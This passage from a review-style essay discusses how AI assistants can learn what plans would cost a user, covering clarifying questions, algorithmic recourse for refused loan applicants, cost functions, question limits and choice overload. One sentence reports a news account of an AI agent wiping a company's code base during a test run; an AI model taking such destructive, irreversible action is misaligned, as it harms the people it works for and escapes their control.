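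| Data source, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Rule, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the software-tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work depends on the missing information. A goal affects nearly every action, while a data source affects only some of them, and an agent can sometimes find the right source by exploring.

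They also state that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it. Their results support this only in part. Late information about data sources did leave agents worse off in the software-tool tasks, but in code repair even the messages that arrived latest helped, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The office tasks were too hard to show a clear pattern, as agents succeeded at no more than 29% even with full instructions.

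Late messages also meant more wasted work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that did not appear in a fully informed run rose from 0% when the message came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%. This is an upper limit on the waste, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

In a separate test of 300 office sessions, the agents could ask a simulated user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If clarifying the goal loses its value as quickly here as in the software-tool tasks, most of these questions came too late to help establish what the user wanted.

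None of the missing information concerned what the user would find hard, so the percentages do not apply to personal plans. But they do support a distinction between proposing a plan and starting on it. An assistant that shows the plan and waits for a reply can be corrected before any work depends on it, while one that starts immediately may get the same correction too late for it to be much use.

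People also discover some burdens only after they have started. Suppose an applicant who is short of money accepts B, and its burden builds up evenly over six months. If they give up after two months, they have already borne 3 of the 9 points, and switching to A adds another 2 if nothing they did under B counts towards it. Their total is 5, compared with 2 if they had started with A. By late in the fifth month, finishing B is easier than switching. Asking at the outset may not have prevented this, because the applicant might have expected to cope. Proposing a one-month trial of the cuts would limit the loss.

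A user cannot try out a step that cannot be undone. Under plan C, the applicant may be unable to return to the old terms once the new loan has paid off the old debts. Assistants that act on a person's behalf can also do irreversible damage themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a news report of an AI agent that wiped a company's code base during a test run. An assistant can rely on corrections for steps that are easy to reverse, but it should ask before taking one that is not.

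### People who accept the first plan

Real people may let mistakes pass. In REVOIR's evaluation, human readers accepted 10 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Most of these looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The sample is small, but it suggests that simulated users object to mistakes more reliably than people do.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether finished plans help people more than information they can use to build their own. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants played career counsellors for students who had been refused internships. Participants chose courses that would improve a student's skills enough for a new application to succeed. Speed mattered because the students were struggling to pay rent and might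 have to drop out, so participants earned a larger bonus for faster plans that worked.

The program that generated the advice had no information about this urgency or about when each course ran. In the first experiment, it gave participants either a finished plan (a set of skill levels that would have led to acceptance) or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The finished plan took two semesters in some tasks and three in others, even though a different choice of courses would have taken two. The table shows the average number of semesters for successful applications, so 2 is the best possible result and 3 the worst.

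| Advice | Applications accepted | Semesters, advice fits timetable | Semesters, advice clashes with timetable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: one finished plan | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Experiment 1: ranked skills | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Experiment 2: bars showing each skill's importance | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Experiment 2: ranked skills | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Experiment 3: two finished plans | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
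| Experiment 3: ranked skills | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Most participants followed the finished plan closely even when it was too slow. Those with the ranked list were just as likely to get the student accepted, and they more often found the faster route. Yet 74% said they preferred the finished plan, mainly because it was specific and made choosing easier. An assistant judged by how much people like its proposals could therefore look successful while giving many users the wrong plan.

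Showing two finished plans raised the acceptance rate to 88% but did not help with speed when both plans were slow. When one of the plans took two semesters, participants usually chose it, and they averaged 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34 for the ranked list.

The participants were advising invented students, and they could not tell the program that a plan was too slow and get another. The experiments therefore show that people often fail to abandon an unsuitable plan on their own, but they do not show that people would stay silent in a conversation. An assistant could make objections more likely by explaining the reasons for its plan. If it tells the applicant that the lender's main concern is the gap between income and spending, an applicant who cannot spend less can see that earning more might also work.

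Silence also matters if the assistant learns from one applicant how to advise the next. Beretta describes a lender's program that assumes getting a degree is easier than changing jobs, when most applicants would rather change jobs. A program with a fixed cost function would keep recommending degrees, but one that learned from people's reactions could revise its assumption. But people who settle for a plan that doesn't suit them would distort what it learned. If risk-averse applicants all accepted B, an assistant that treated acceptance as proof of a good match would conclude that 70% of applicants were time-poor, when only 50% were.

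### Letting people explore the changes themselves

Beretta's Feature Space Navigator goes further than a ranked list by leaving the search for a plan to the applicant. It is a prototype with a slider for each item in the applicant's file, coloured to show how the lender's model would score each possible value. When the applicant moves one slider, the program recalculates the colours on all of them. It needs no cost function, because applicants can avoid changes they would find too hard.

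In Beretta's example, a refused applicant lowers the amount they want to borrow, which improves the score but not enough. They then change the length of the loan, and the model approves the application. But Beretta acknowledges that exploring by hand could become tiring or confusing with many items. The sliders also allow combinations that make no sense in real life. Beretta has not yet tested the prototype on users, so nobody knows whether they would find better plans with it than by correcting a proposal.

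Lenders may not want to provide such a tool either. Upadhyay and colleagues note that institutions resist revealing how their models work, partly because applicants could learn to game them. The sliders reveal far more than a single plan does. An assistant with access to the model could offer a limited version in conversation by proposing B and then answering questions such as "What if I cut half as much and worked one extra shift a week?" The applicant could then adjust the plan without explaining why the original was too hard.

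## How well costs can be guessed or stated

In the loan example, the assistant knew that half of all applicants were short of time and that extra shifts would cost them 9 points. A real assistant would have to guess both numbers. Hedging and option sets work only if these guesses are roughly right. Asking relies on them less, but it requires the applicant to know how hard a plan would be. Asking therefore makes more sense when the applicant's answers seem more reliable than the assistant's guesses.

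### Guessing from a person's record

Researchers in algorithmic recourse usually guess that a plan is easier the less it changes in a person's record. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this with 362 people in Japan who had jobs, no existing loans and an interest in getting a car loan. The participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income and filled in a profile of 16 items, such as education, job title and working hours. Two weeks later, each received a rejection and five plans for getting approved. Each plan listed what the participant would have to change to match the profile of someone who earned a third more. One plan had the fewest changes, one had the smallest total change, and three were random.

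Participants rated each plan from 1 to 7 on acceptance, the researchers' term for whether the plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection, and on whether they would carry it out. Acceptance had no relation to distance. Willingness to carry out the plan was highest at the smallest distance, fell as the distance began to grow, and then levelled off.

The finding on acceptance is weak evidence about cost, because a plan can be a convincing explanation and still be very hard to follow. One participant gave 7 out of 7 to a plan that involved rising from employee to company president, remarking that the two careers were too different. Another gave a 2 to a plan to get a university degree and wrote, "That's it?"

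Willingness to act is closer to cost, and the results for it give distance some support. People prefer a plan with one small change to a plan with ten. But distance could not distinguish between the longer plans, and its values are questionable even for short ones. The university degree had a distance of 0.40, only twice the 0.20 for working about two more hours a day. Ratings also varied considerably between people.

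Weights set by experts can be a worse guide to people's preferences than plain distance. In a pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues had 20 online workers choose between two ways of reversing a loan refusal in each of 20 scenarios. The researchers had weighted each kind of change by how hard they thought it was, and they picked pairs in which the weights favoured one plan and plain distance favoured the other. Participants chose the plan that the weights favoured only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

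Distance did better than the other measure in about 64% of the pairs, but this doesn't show that distance is a good measure, because the pairs included only cases where the two measures gave different answers. The participants also disagreed with one another. Two of them considered borrowing less the easiest change, but one ranked improving a credit score second and the other ranked it last.

A prior over costs has to represent this kind of disagreement. Yadav and colleagues draw cost functions at random, so the functions vary, but not necessarily in the same way as real people's costs.

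### What language models infer from a request

A language model that gives advice without asking anything has to fill in the missing details. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on how people write their requests. They had 1,000 US adults write prompts asking for spending and investing advice. They simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22, using prompts from respondents of similar age, income and employment. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

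Most respondents would have done better by the standards of economic theory if they had followed the AI's financial advice, but the advice varied with who had written the prompt. Prompts from women and from people with little financial knowledge led to a smaller share of savings in stocks. Prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to lower saving rates. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's summary for MIT Sloan, reports that wealth at age 60 was about $50,000 lower for women and for people with little financial knowledge, and almost $100,000 lower for those new to AI financial advice.

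Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender, to find out how much of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings came from wording. About two thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the label alone. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used "strategy" and "crypto".

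A smaller share in stocks may suit someone who would lose sleep over a market crash, and the simulation measured wealth, not how hard people would find the advice to follow. But a gender label is weak evidence about one person's tolerance for risk, and a user would not know that the label had changed the recommendation. Choukhmane told Vereckey that if the model is making a reasonable inference, it should ideally make that explicit to the user.

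More detailed prompts improved the advice. With ordinary prompts, the model advised people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. When prompts gave the person's full finances and the economic assumptions, the model recommended steadier spending and relied less on rules of thumb. However, these prompts also asked for professional advice based on economic theory, so the personal details may not explain all of the improvement.

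### Language models as stand-ins for people

A lender could build a better prior by asking many people which of two changes they would find easier. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, turn such comparisons into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each change has a strength, *s*, which is higher for easier changes:

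*probability that change 1 is easier than change 2 = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)*

The cost of a change is −ln *s*, where *s* is the change's strength. If people say cutting spending is easier than working extra shifts in three out of four comparisons, spending cuts have three times the strength of extra shifts, so extra shifts have a cost that is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

An assistant needs to know how much harder one change is than another, because ranking changes by difficulty does not settle which plan is easier. Rawal and Lakkaraju give an example with four changes, where one plan combines the easiest and the hardest and the other combines the two in between. If the strengths, from easiest to hardest, are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first plan has a 55% chance of being easier. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking is the same but the chance is 32%. In simulations, the method could recover the costs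 of single changes from comparisons of whole plans, but the simulated answers came from the Bradley–Terry model, which the method assumes is correct.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed four metrics for checking whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful measure of distance. Among the commonly used functions they compared, Bradley–Terry methods did best, but only when language models supplied additional labels in place of people. They prompted the models with a description of what a cost function should reflect. The additional labels probably helped largely because a language model can make thousands of comparisons, while a person may tire after a few dozen, which is not many for a file with 20 items.

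A language model's labels are useful only if its judgements resemble people's. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five studies of how people respond to AI explanations and ran them on 14 models. It scored each model by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the human reference and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.76 for interest in recommended films, 0.71 for learning from explanations, 0.67 for relying on AI advice appropriately and 0.57 for improving an AI model. The lowest average, 0.51, was for willingness to follow a recourse plan.

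The recourse score is the correlation between a model's willingness to follow plans and the plans' distance, so it does not directly measure agreement with people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley generated 200 new plans for 39 applicants in a German credit dataset because the materials from Tominaga and colleagues' study were unavailable. A model gets a perfect score if its willingness falls with every increase in distance, but the Japanese participants' willingness levelled off. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the highest score, 0.76, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.50. These scores do not show which of the two rates plans more like a person would.

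Recourse is also hard to compare with the other tasks. Those tasks had only three or six conditions to rank, so swapping two of them could change a model's score a lot. The low average for recourse is therefore weak evidence that models judge personal costs less accurately than other things.

Estimating how much the ratings vary is a bigger problem for hedging and option sets. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley caution that sampling one model repeatedly does not show that its answers vary as people's do. In the loan example, extra shifts have an average cost rating of 5.7. An assistant that knew only this average could not tell whether everyone finds them moderately hard or half of all applicants find them nearly unbearable, so it would have no reason to pair them with spending cuts.

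### What people get wrong about their own costs

Such uncertain guesses are a reason to ask users instead, but people also misjudge their own plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, their average prediction was 48.6 days.

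An error of this size doesn't necessarily lead an applicant to the wrong plan. If they underestimate the cost of every plan by the same proportion, the easiest plan still looks easiest. If they underestimate only one plan, by the same 39% as the students, the best plan in the loan example still looks best to time-poor and money-tight applicants, whichever plan they misjudge. But a risk-averse applicant who underestimated spending cuts this much would see a cost of 2.4 instead of 4 and prefer them to extra shifts, which cost 3, giving them a regret of 1 point.

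The error matters more when the applicant is deciding whether to try for the loan at all, because then they compare a plan with doing nothing. Someone who would accept a burden of up to 6 points might start a plan that looks like 5.5 and turns out to be 9.

Buehler and colleagues found that the students had concentrated on how they expected the work to go and made little use of how similar work had gone before. In one experiment, the optimistic bias disappeared when participants had to connect their past experience with their prediction. So an assistant could ask an applicant how long they kept to their last budget, why they stopped, and what would be different this time. People tended to overestimate how long others would take, so an assistant that corrects for optimism could overcorrect.

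Risk tolerance poses a different problem, because the result depends on how someone measures it. For *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These included questions about how willing people are to take risks, games and gambles with money at stake, and questions about how often people did risky things such as smoking. People's descriptions of themselves were only weakly related to how they behaved in the games.

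The study suggests that stated risk tolerance is reliable. People's answers to the different questions were consistent enough to reveal a general willingness to take risks, which was also related to risky activities in real life. This willingness was highly stable in 109 people whom the researchers retested after six months. An assistant deciding whether to recommend refinancing would therefore probably do better to ask the applicant about risk directly than to have them play a gambling game. A stable answer can still be misleading for a particular loan, since someone who likes risk in general may have a family that could not afford higher payments.

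*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only while answering a question, so how they are asked affects what they prefer. In a well-known experiment, people consider one bet with a high chance of winning a modest sum and another with a low chance of winning a large one. Many choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, apparently because naming a price draws their attention to the size of the prize.

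An applicant comparing plans might likewise think mainly about money when asked how much extra pay would make evening shifts worthwhile, but mainly about their evenings when asked to choose between those shifts and spending cuts. If the answers conflict, the assistant cannot assume that one is the true cost and the other a mistake. This is also a problem for calculations of regret, which assume each person has one true cost for every plan.

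A person who cannot say whether to rate the burden of extra shifts as a 6 or an 8 may still be certain that working them would be worse than selling a car they hardly use. Preferences are most likely to depend on wording when the options are close in value or unfamiliar, and a wrong choice between close options does little harm.

### Limits and difficulty scores

Recourse programs usually let people state which changes they can make and how difficult each one is. Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*, compared these two kinds of input with 30 participants, who played loan applicants whose requests a model had rejected. In one version, participants could set limits, such as by ruling out a change or capping how much their income could rise. In another, they weighted each item by how difficult it was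 to change. A third version allowed both, and a fourth neither. Participants had up to five rounds to find a plan they considered useful.

| What participants could state | Found a useful plan | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits only | 91.7% | 2.25 |
| Difficulty weights only | 90.0% | 2.28 |
| Both | 95.0% | 2.12 |

Participants found setting limits easier and less frustrating than setting weights, but they rated the resulting plans about equally feasible and satisfying. When they could use both, they relied on weights much less. Many did not understand what the weights did. One participant gave an item a weight of 10 and found that the program still proposed changing it. Another doubted that anyone could convert a subjective opinion into an accurate number. However, 11 of the 30 participants liked that weights were simple and did not require details.

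These ratings cannot show which kind of statement is more accurate. The participants were imagining someone else's life and could make up details, so there were no real costs to compare their answers with.

The same problem affects *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024), in which 12 students played two invented loan applicants. One interface proposed a plan and asked how difficult each change would be, from "very difficult" to "very easy". The other let participants alter any item but did not learn from their preferences. Some students found the first interface quicker and others enjoyed the greater control of the second, but none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, and with 12 participants only a very large difference could have been.

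Limits are easier to state than costs, but a mistaken limit can do more damage. Budde and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could potentially change four items: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. They ruled out some of these items at random for each applicant. An exact search used complete information about how the items affect one another and considered only plans that led to a realistic profile. A faster program, trained to produce plans for many people, treated realism as a goal rather than a requirement.

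| Items the applicant can change | Exact search finds a plan | Fast program finds a plan | Fast program's plans lead to a realistic profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two items ruled out, the exact search found a plan for barely half of the applicants. The fast program still found one for nearly everybody, but about half of its plans led to profiles less plausible than the applicants' original ones. If the limits are real, an applicant is better off learning that no plan was found than receiving one they can't follow. But an applicant who rules out a change they could make but would hate may lose the only plan that would have worked.

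People do seem to describe costly changes as impossible. When Choudhury and colleagues tested how far their participants would go, one said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. Changing jobs may be very costly for this person, but it is not impossible. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that a program can treat the limits people state as hard constraints, but here that program would never mention a job that might have paid 25% more.

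Treating every limit as a matter of difficulty causes the opposite error. When Budde and colleagues replaced the limits with rankings of difficulty, the exact search again found a plan for 95.9% of applicants. But it still proposed the change a person liked least in 39 to 49% of cases, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. Such a plan would be useless to anyone who could not make that change at all. An assistant could reduce both errors by asking what would have to happen for a change to be possible whenever a stated limit rules out a promising plan.

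### Ratings, choices and circumstances

Direct ratings are quick, and an assistant can put them straight into a calculation, but two people may mean different things by a 7. This is a bigger problem when the assistant combines many people's ratings into a prior than when it chooses a plan for one person, because then it only compares that person's ratings with each other.

People can choose between concrete plans without using a scale, and this method has the best evidence from real people. Choudhury and colleagues followed their pilot with a study of 41 participants, recruited through a US university and personal contacts. In the first session, each participant chose between two plans for each of 25 imagined loan refusals, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate that person's weights from the choices. In the second session, participants saw new pairs in which their own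 weights favoured one plan and plain distance favoured the other. They chose the plan their weights favoured 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose the other plan more often.

This is much better than the 36% for the researchers' own weights, and it supports the approach of PEAR, De Toni and colleagues' program that learns from choices between plans. It shows that people differ in consistent ways and that 25 choices can reveal much of the difference. But Choudhury and colleagues used imagined choices to predict more imagined choices of the same kind. If a participant wrongly believed that extra shifts would be easy, they would make the same mistake in both sessions, and the prediction would count as a success.

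People are less likely to be wrong about their circumstances, such as whether they have free evenings, than about what they would find costly, and the wording of the question affects their answers less. However, an assistant that asks about circumstances still has to do some guessing about what they imply about cost. For example, a person may need their free evenings to recover from an illness, or may have no free evenings but be glad to swap a hobby for paid work.

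The loan example can show how much this weakens the question. Suppose that 90% of time-poor applicants have no free evenings, but neither do 20% of the others, and that everyone answers truthfully. The assistant recommends spending cuts to people with no free evenings and extra shifts to everyone else. The expected cost is then:

*0.5 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9) + 0.3 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2) + 0.2 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.0*

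The factual question is worth 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 points. The direct question about time is worth 2.3 if everyone answers correctly, but only 1.1 if one answer in five is wrong. The factual question is therefore better if people misjudge their own constraints about one time in six, and worse if they rarely do. If the assistant poorly understands how circumstances relate to costs, the factual question is better only if people misjudge their constraints even more often.

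An assistant can also combine direct questions with a choice between plans. It might ask about the applicant's free evenings and savings to rule out the least suitable plans, then offer the two that remain. If the applicant has free evenings but strongly prefers spending cuts, the assistant has reason to ask why, and the answer may be something that none of its profiles includes.

### Following people through real plans

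None of the participants in these loan studies had to carry out a plan. They rated or chose plans after an imagined loan refusal, and the simulated savers followed all the advice without difficulty. To find out whether guesses or users' own answers are closer to the actual costs, researchers would have to follow people with a real goal from the first conversation until they reach it or give up.

Before participants started a plan, a language model would estimate the cost of each plan from the person's record alone. Participants would then rate the plans, choose between pairs of them and answer factual questions about their circumstances. The order of these tasks would be random because earlier questions can influence later answers. Over the following months, the researchers would record the hours and money each person spent, how hard they were finding the plan that week, and whether they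 were still following it. They would ask every week because people may remember a plan as easier once it has worked.

Each person can carry out only one plan, so nobody would learn what the alternatives would have cost them. Researchers could randomly assign each participant one of the plans they were willing to try, then compare groups of similar people. They would have to keep track of participants who gave up, because leaving them out would make the hardest plans look easier than they are.

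Starting with loans would be awkward because the study would need people whom a lender had just refused. Fitness and study plans would be easier because every week many people begin one, and they often know within a month or two whether they can keep it up. If the language model's estimates predicted who gave up as well as people's own answers did, an assistant would have little reason to ask about costs. If a few factual questions predicted this better than either the estimates or people's own answers, the assistant could ask those questions and leave out the ratings.

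## What questions and choices cost the person who must deal with them

Asking a loan applicant about their free evenings makes sense only if the answer would improve the plan enough to justify the trouble of giving it. The earlier calculations left that trouble as an unknown number of points and assumed that comparing plans took no effort. Real people tire of answering questions and comparing plans, and the impatient simulated users who quit partway imitated this only crudely. Less obviously, people who have answered a few questions check the resulting plan less carefully.

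### The effort of answering

Tests of AI assistants that consider the user's burden at all usually just count questions. By that measure, asking a customer to confirm the only order they have placed is as bad as asking whether they would accept a particular replacement, although only the second question tells the assistant anything. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, define a user-attention cost that tells the two apart:

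*cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)*

Every question costs between 1 and 3 units, except identity checks and confirmations that a company's rules require, which cost nothing. A language model scores each question for readability and value. Readability, from 0 to 20, depends on how clear and short the message is, whether it asks for only one thing, and how much work it takes to answer. Value, from 0 to 10, is high only if the user has not already given the answer, the assistant cannot look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. The model is not given the reply, so a sensible question does not lose points if the answer is unhelpful.

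In the loan example, the question "Is time your tightest constraint?" might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, and so cost 1.2 units. If the applicant says "no", the follow-up "Is it money or risk?" is just as easy to read, but extra shifts are the best plan either way. The follow-up might therefore score only 1 for value and cost 2.0 units.

An extra penalty for low-value questions makes sense only if people find pointless questions more burdensome than useful ones, apart from any effect on the plan. Otherwise the penalty would seem to count the same fault twice, since a pointless question already fails to improve the plan. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their scores. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation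 with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time.

Nearly all of that agreement came from the value score, which on its own matched the annotators' judgements 73.6% of the time. Readability alone and the number of words in the questions each matched them about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A long question with a clear purpose therefore seems to tire people less than a short one that the assistant had no need to ask. The number of questions was also a weak guide, since annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

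There were only two annotators, and they were reading other people's conversations. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 90 people themselves answered two questions before each of three recommendations about everyday decisions. They rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering had taken extra effort. But the researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions for each topic, and each question came with two ready-made answers that stated an advantage and a drawback. An open question such as "What would make a plan hard for you?" takes much more effort to answer.

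### Limits on the number of questions

An interruption budget is a hard limit on how many optional questions an assistant can ask during a task. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of one, two and three questions with eight language models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. GPT-5.5 played the customer and gave details only when the assistant asked for them. For example, a simulated shopper might ask for milk and cream without mentioning their diet, preferred package size or price limit. Without a limit, the assistants asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. In the table, reward is the task outcome's score out of 100, and the gain from asking is the increase in reward over the same models when they could not ask any questions.

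| Limit on questions | Attention cost, relative to no limit | Reward lost | Share of the gain from asking kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 48% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 64% | 2.8 | 80% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Assistants with a limit kept 86 to 94% of their total reward, but they could earn much of that reward without asking anything, for example by looking up an order. An assistant cannot look up whether someone dreads evening shifts, so the last column is a better guide to how a limit would affect a personal plan.

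Even by that measure, a limit of one question kept about half the gain for about a quarter of the attention cost. Raising the limit from two to three added 9 percentage points of gain and 16 of attention cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, about half the average for all questions. A limit of three would therefore benefit only people who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid a unit of attention cost.

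The number of questions a model should be allowed depends on how well it uses them. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 on average and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. If saving one unit of the user's attention is worth three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best when allowed two or three questions, and the other five when allowed one. Telling the models to ask sparingly did not replace a limit, because it reduced the attention they required by only 16%.

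A tight limit on questions works less well when the user holds many facts. In a second set of tasks, the assistant researched a question while the user held 2 to 20 clues and revealed one per answer. Limits of one to eight questions reduced demands on the user's attention by only 16% on average and lowered reward by 3.1 points. A loan applicant with unusual circumstances may be more like this user than like the shopper, but an assistant that stops after one question would not find that out.

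Zhang and colleagues also had the assistants review each question before asking it, using a record of everything the user had said and the assistant had looked up. This lowered the attention cost by a further 13% and the reward by less than one point. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed more and less valuable questions alike.

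Even with the record, the review sometimes treated options listed on a product page in the shopping tasks as things the customer had already said they wanted, so it blocked questions that the assistant should have asked. A loan assistant could make the same mistake if it found that an applicant's employer offers evening shifts and concluded that the applicant is willing to work them.

### Questions people would rather not answer

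The attention cost has no term for privacy. The question "Are you being treated for an illness?" is short and clear, only the applicant can answer it, and the answer could rule out half the plans on the list. Its attention cost would therefore be close to the minimum of 1 unit, about the same as for asking a shopper which colour they want. Many people would find the question about illness much harder because it is private, even though it takes no effort to answer.

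Savings, illnesses and dependants are among the things people can report most accurately, but people also tend to keep them private, especially from a lender. If a question about them leads someone to give a vague or false answer, the assistant loses the accuracy that was the reason for asking about facts. If it makes them leave, they get no plan.

An assistant can often ask about a limit without asking for the reason. Asking "Could you spend $300 less a month?" lets it distinguish a borrower with medical bills from one who eats out, without either having to say where the money goes. If it shows extra shifts and spending cuts side by side, the applicant reveals even less, because they can pick one without explaining anything. When the assistant needs a private fact, it can say what the answer would change and let the person skip the question. The record of earlier answers that improved the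 assistants' questions also spares people from repeating themselves, but if the assistant keeps it after the conversation ends, a remark about an illness stays on file.

### Choice overload

When an assistant shows several plans, the user has to compare them instead of answering questions. The best-known evidence that this can go badly comes from a study published in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. More shoppers stopped when the table had 24 jams than when it had six, but 30% of those who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In a second experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from six. Only 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

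Researchers use the term "choice overload" for cases where more options make people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they chose. This effect contradicts the assumption behind expected minimum cost, which is that an extra plan can only help because people can ignore it.

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of a larger set of options was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. One of the experiments repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and another repeated the chocolate study, and neither found overload. Published experiments were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, and older experiments more likely than recent ones, which suggests that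 the early results exaggerated the effect.

An average effect of zero can result from real effects in opposite directions, and the results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people who knew the products well or already had clear preferences did better with more options. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to get the choice over with. Once the analysis accounted for these conditions, the effect of larger sets was significant.

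All four can apply to someone choosing a plan. An applicant who has just been refused a loan has probably never thought about whether they would rather give up evenings or spending money. Each plan affects their time, money and risk, and they may have turned to an assistant to avoid weighing these things themselves. So the average of zero is less reassuring for personal plans than for a choice of jam.

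A large field experiment supports the idea that people sometimes respond to a long list by not reading it. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1.6 million customers of an online shop received messages recommending varying numbers of products. As the number of products grew, the chance of a purchase first rose and then fell. Up to 64% of the fall came from customers becoming less likely to click on anything. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the shop was Alibaba, and the messages suggested products similar to one the customer had looked at but not bought.

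### Similar options and different ones

The similarity of those products may be part of the explanation. Research on film recommendations suggests that the difficulty of choosing depends less on the length of a list than on how many good options it contains. *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists* (Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment by Bollen and colleagues, who gave people their five best matches, their twenty best matches, or their five best matches plus fifteen weaker films. People found the twenty best more attractive than the five best but harder to choose from, and they ended up about equally satisfied with all three lists. They found it easier to choose from the list with fifteen weaker films than from the twenty best, although the two lists were the same length.

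*Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) reports that Bollen and colleagues recommended adding some lower-quality items to a list to make it seem more varied and the choice more satisfying. This is harmless for films, where a bad pick wastes an evening, but if an assistant added weak plans to its list, someone might choose one and follow it for months.

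Willemsen and colleagues instead tried making the good options less alike. They varied how much the films on a list differed while keeping the predicted ratings about the same. People found the more varied lists more attractive and less difficult to choose from. In a follow-up, *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016) compared short, varied lists with ordinary lists of the highest-rated films. People were just as satisfied with the varied lists and needed less effort to choose from them.

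Willemsen and colleagues point out that very different options can be hard to choose between because picking one means giving up a lot of something else. This may be a bigger problem for plans than for films. A person who picks a thriller over a comedy gives up very little, but a person choosing between extra shifts and hard spending cuts has to decide which part of their life to make worse.

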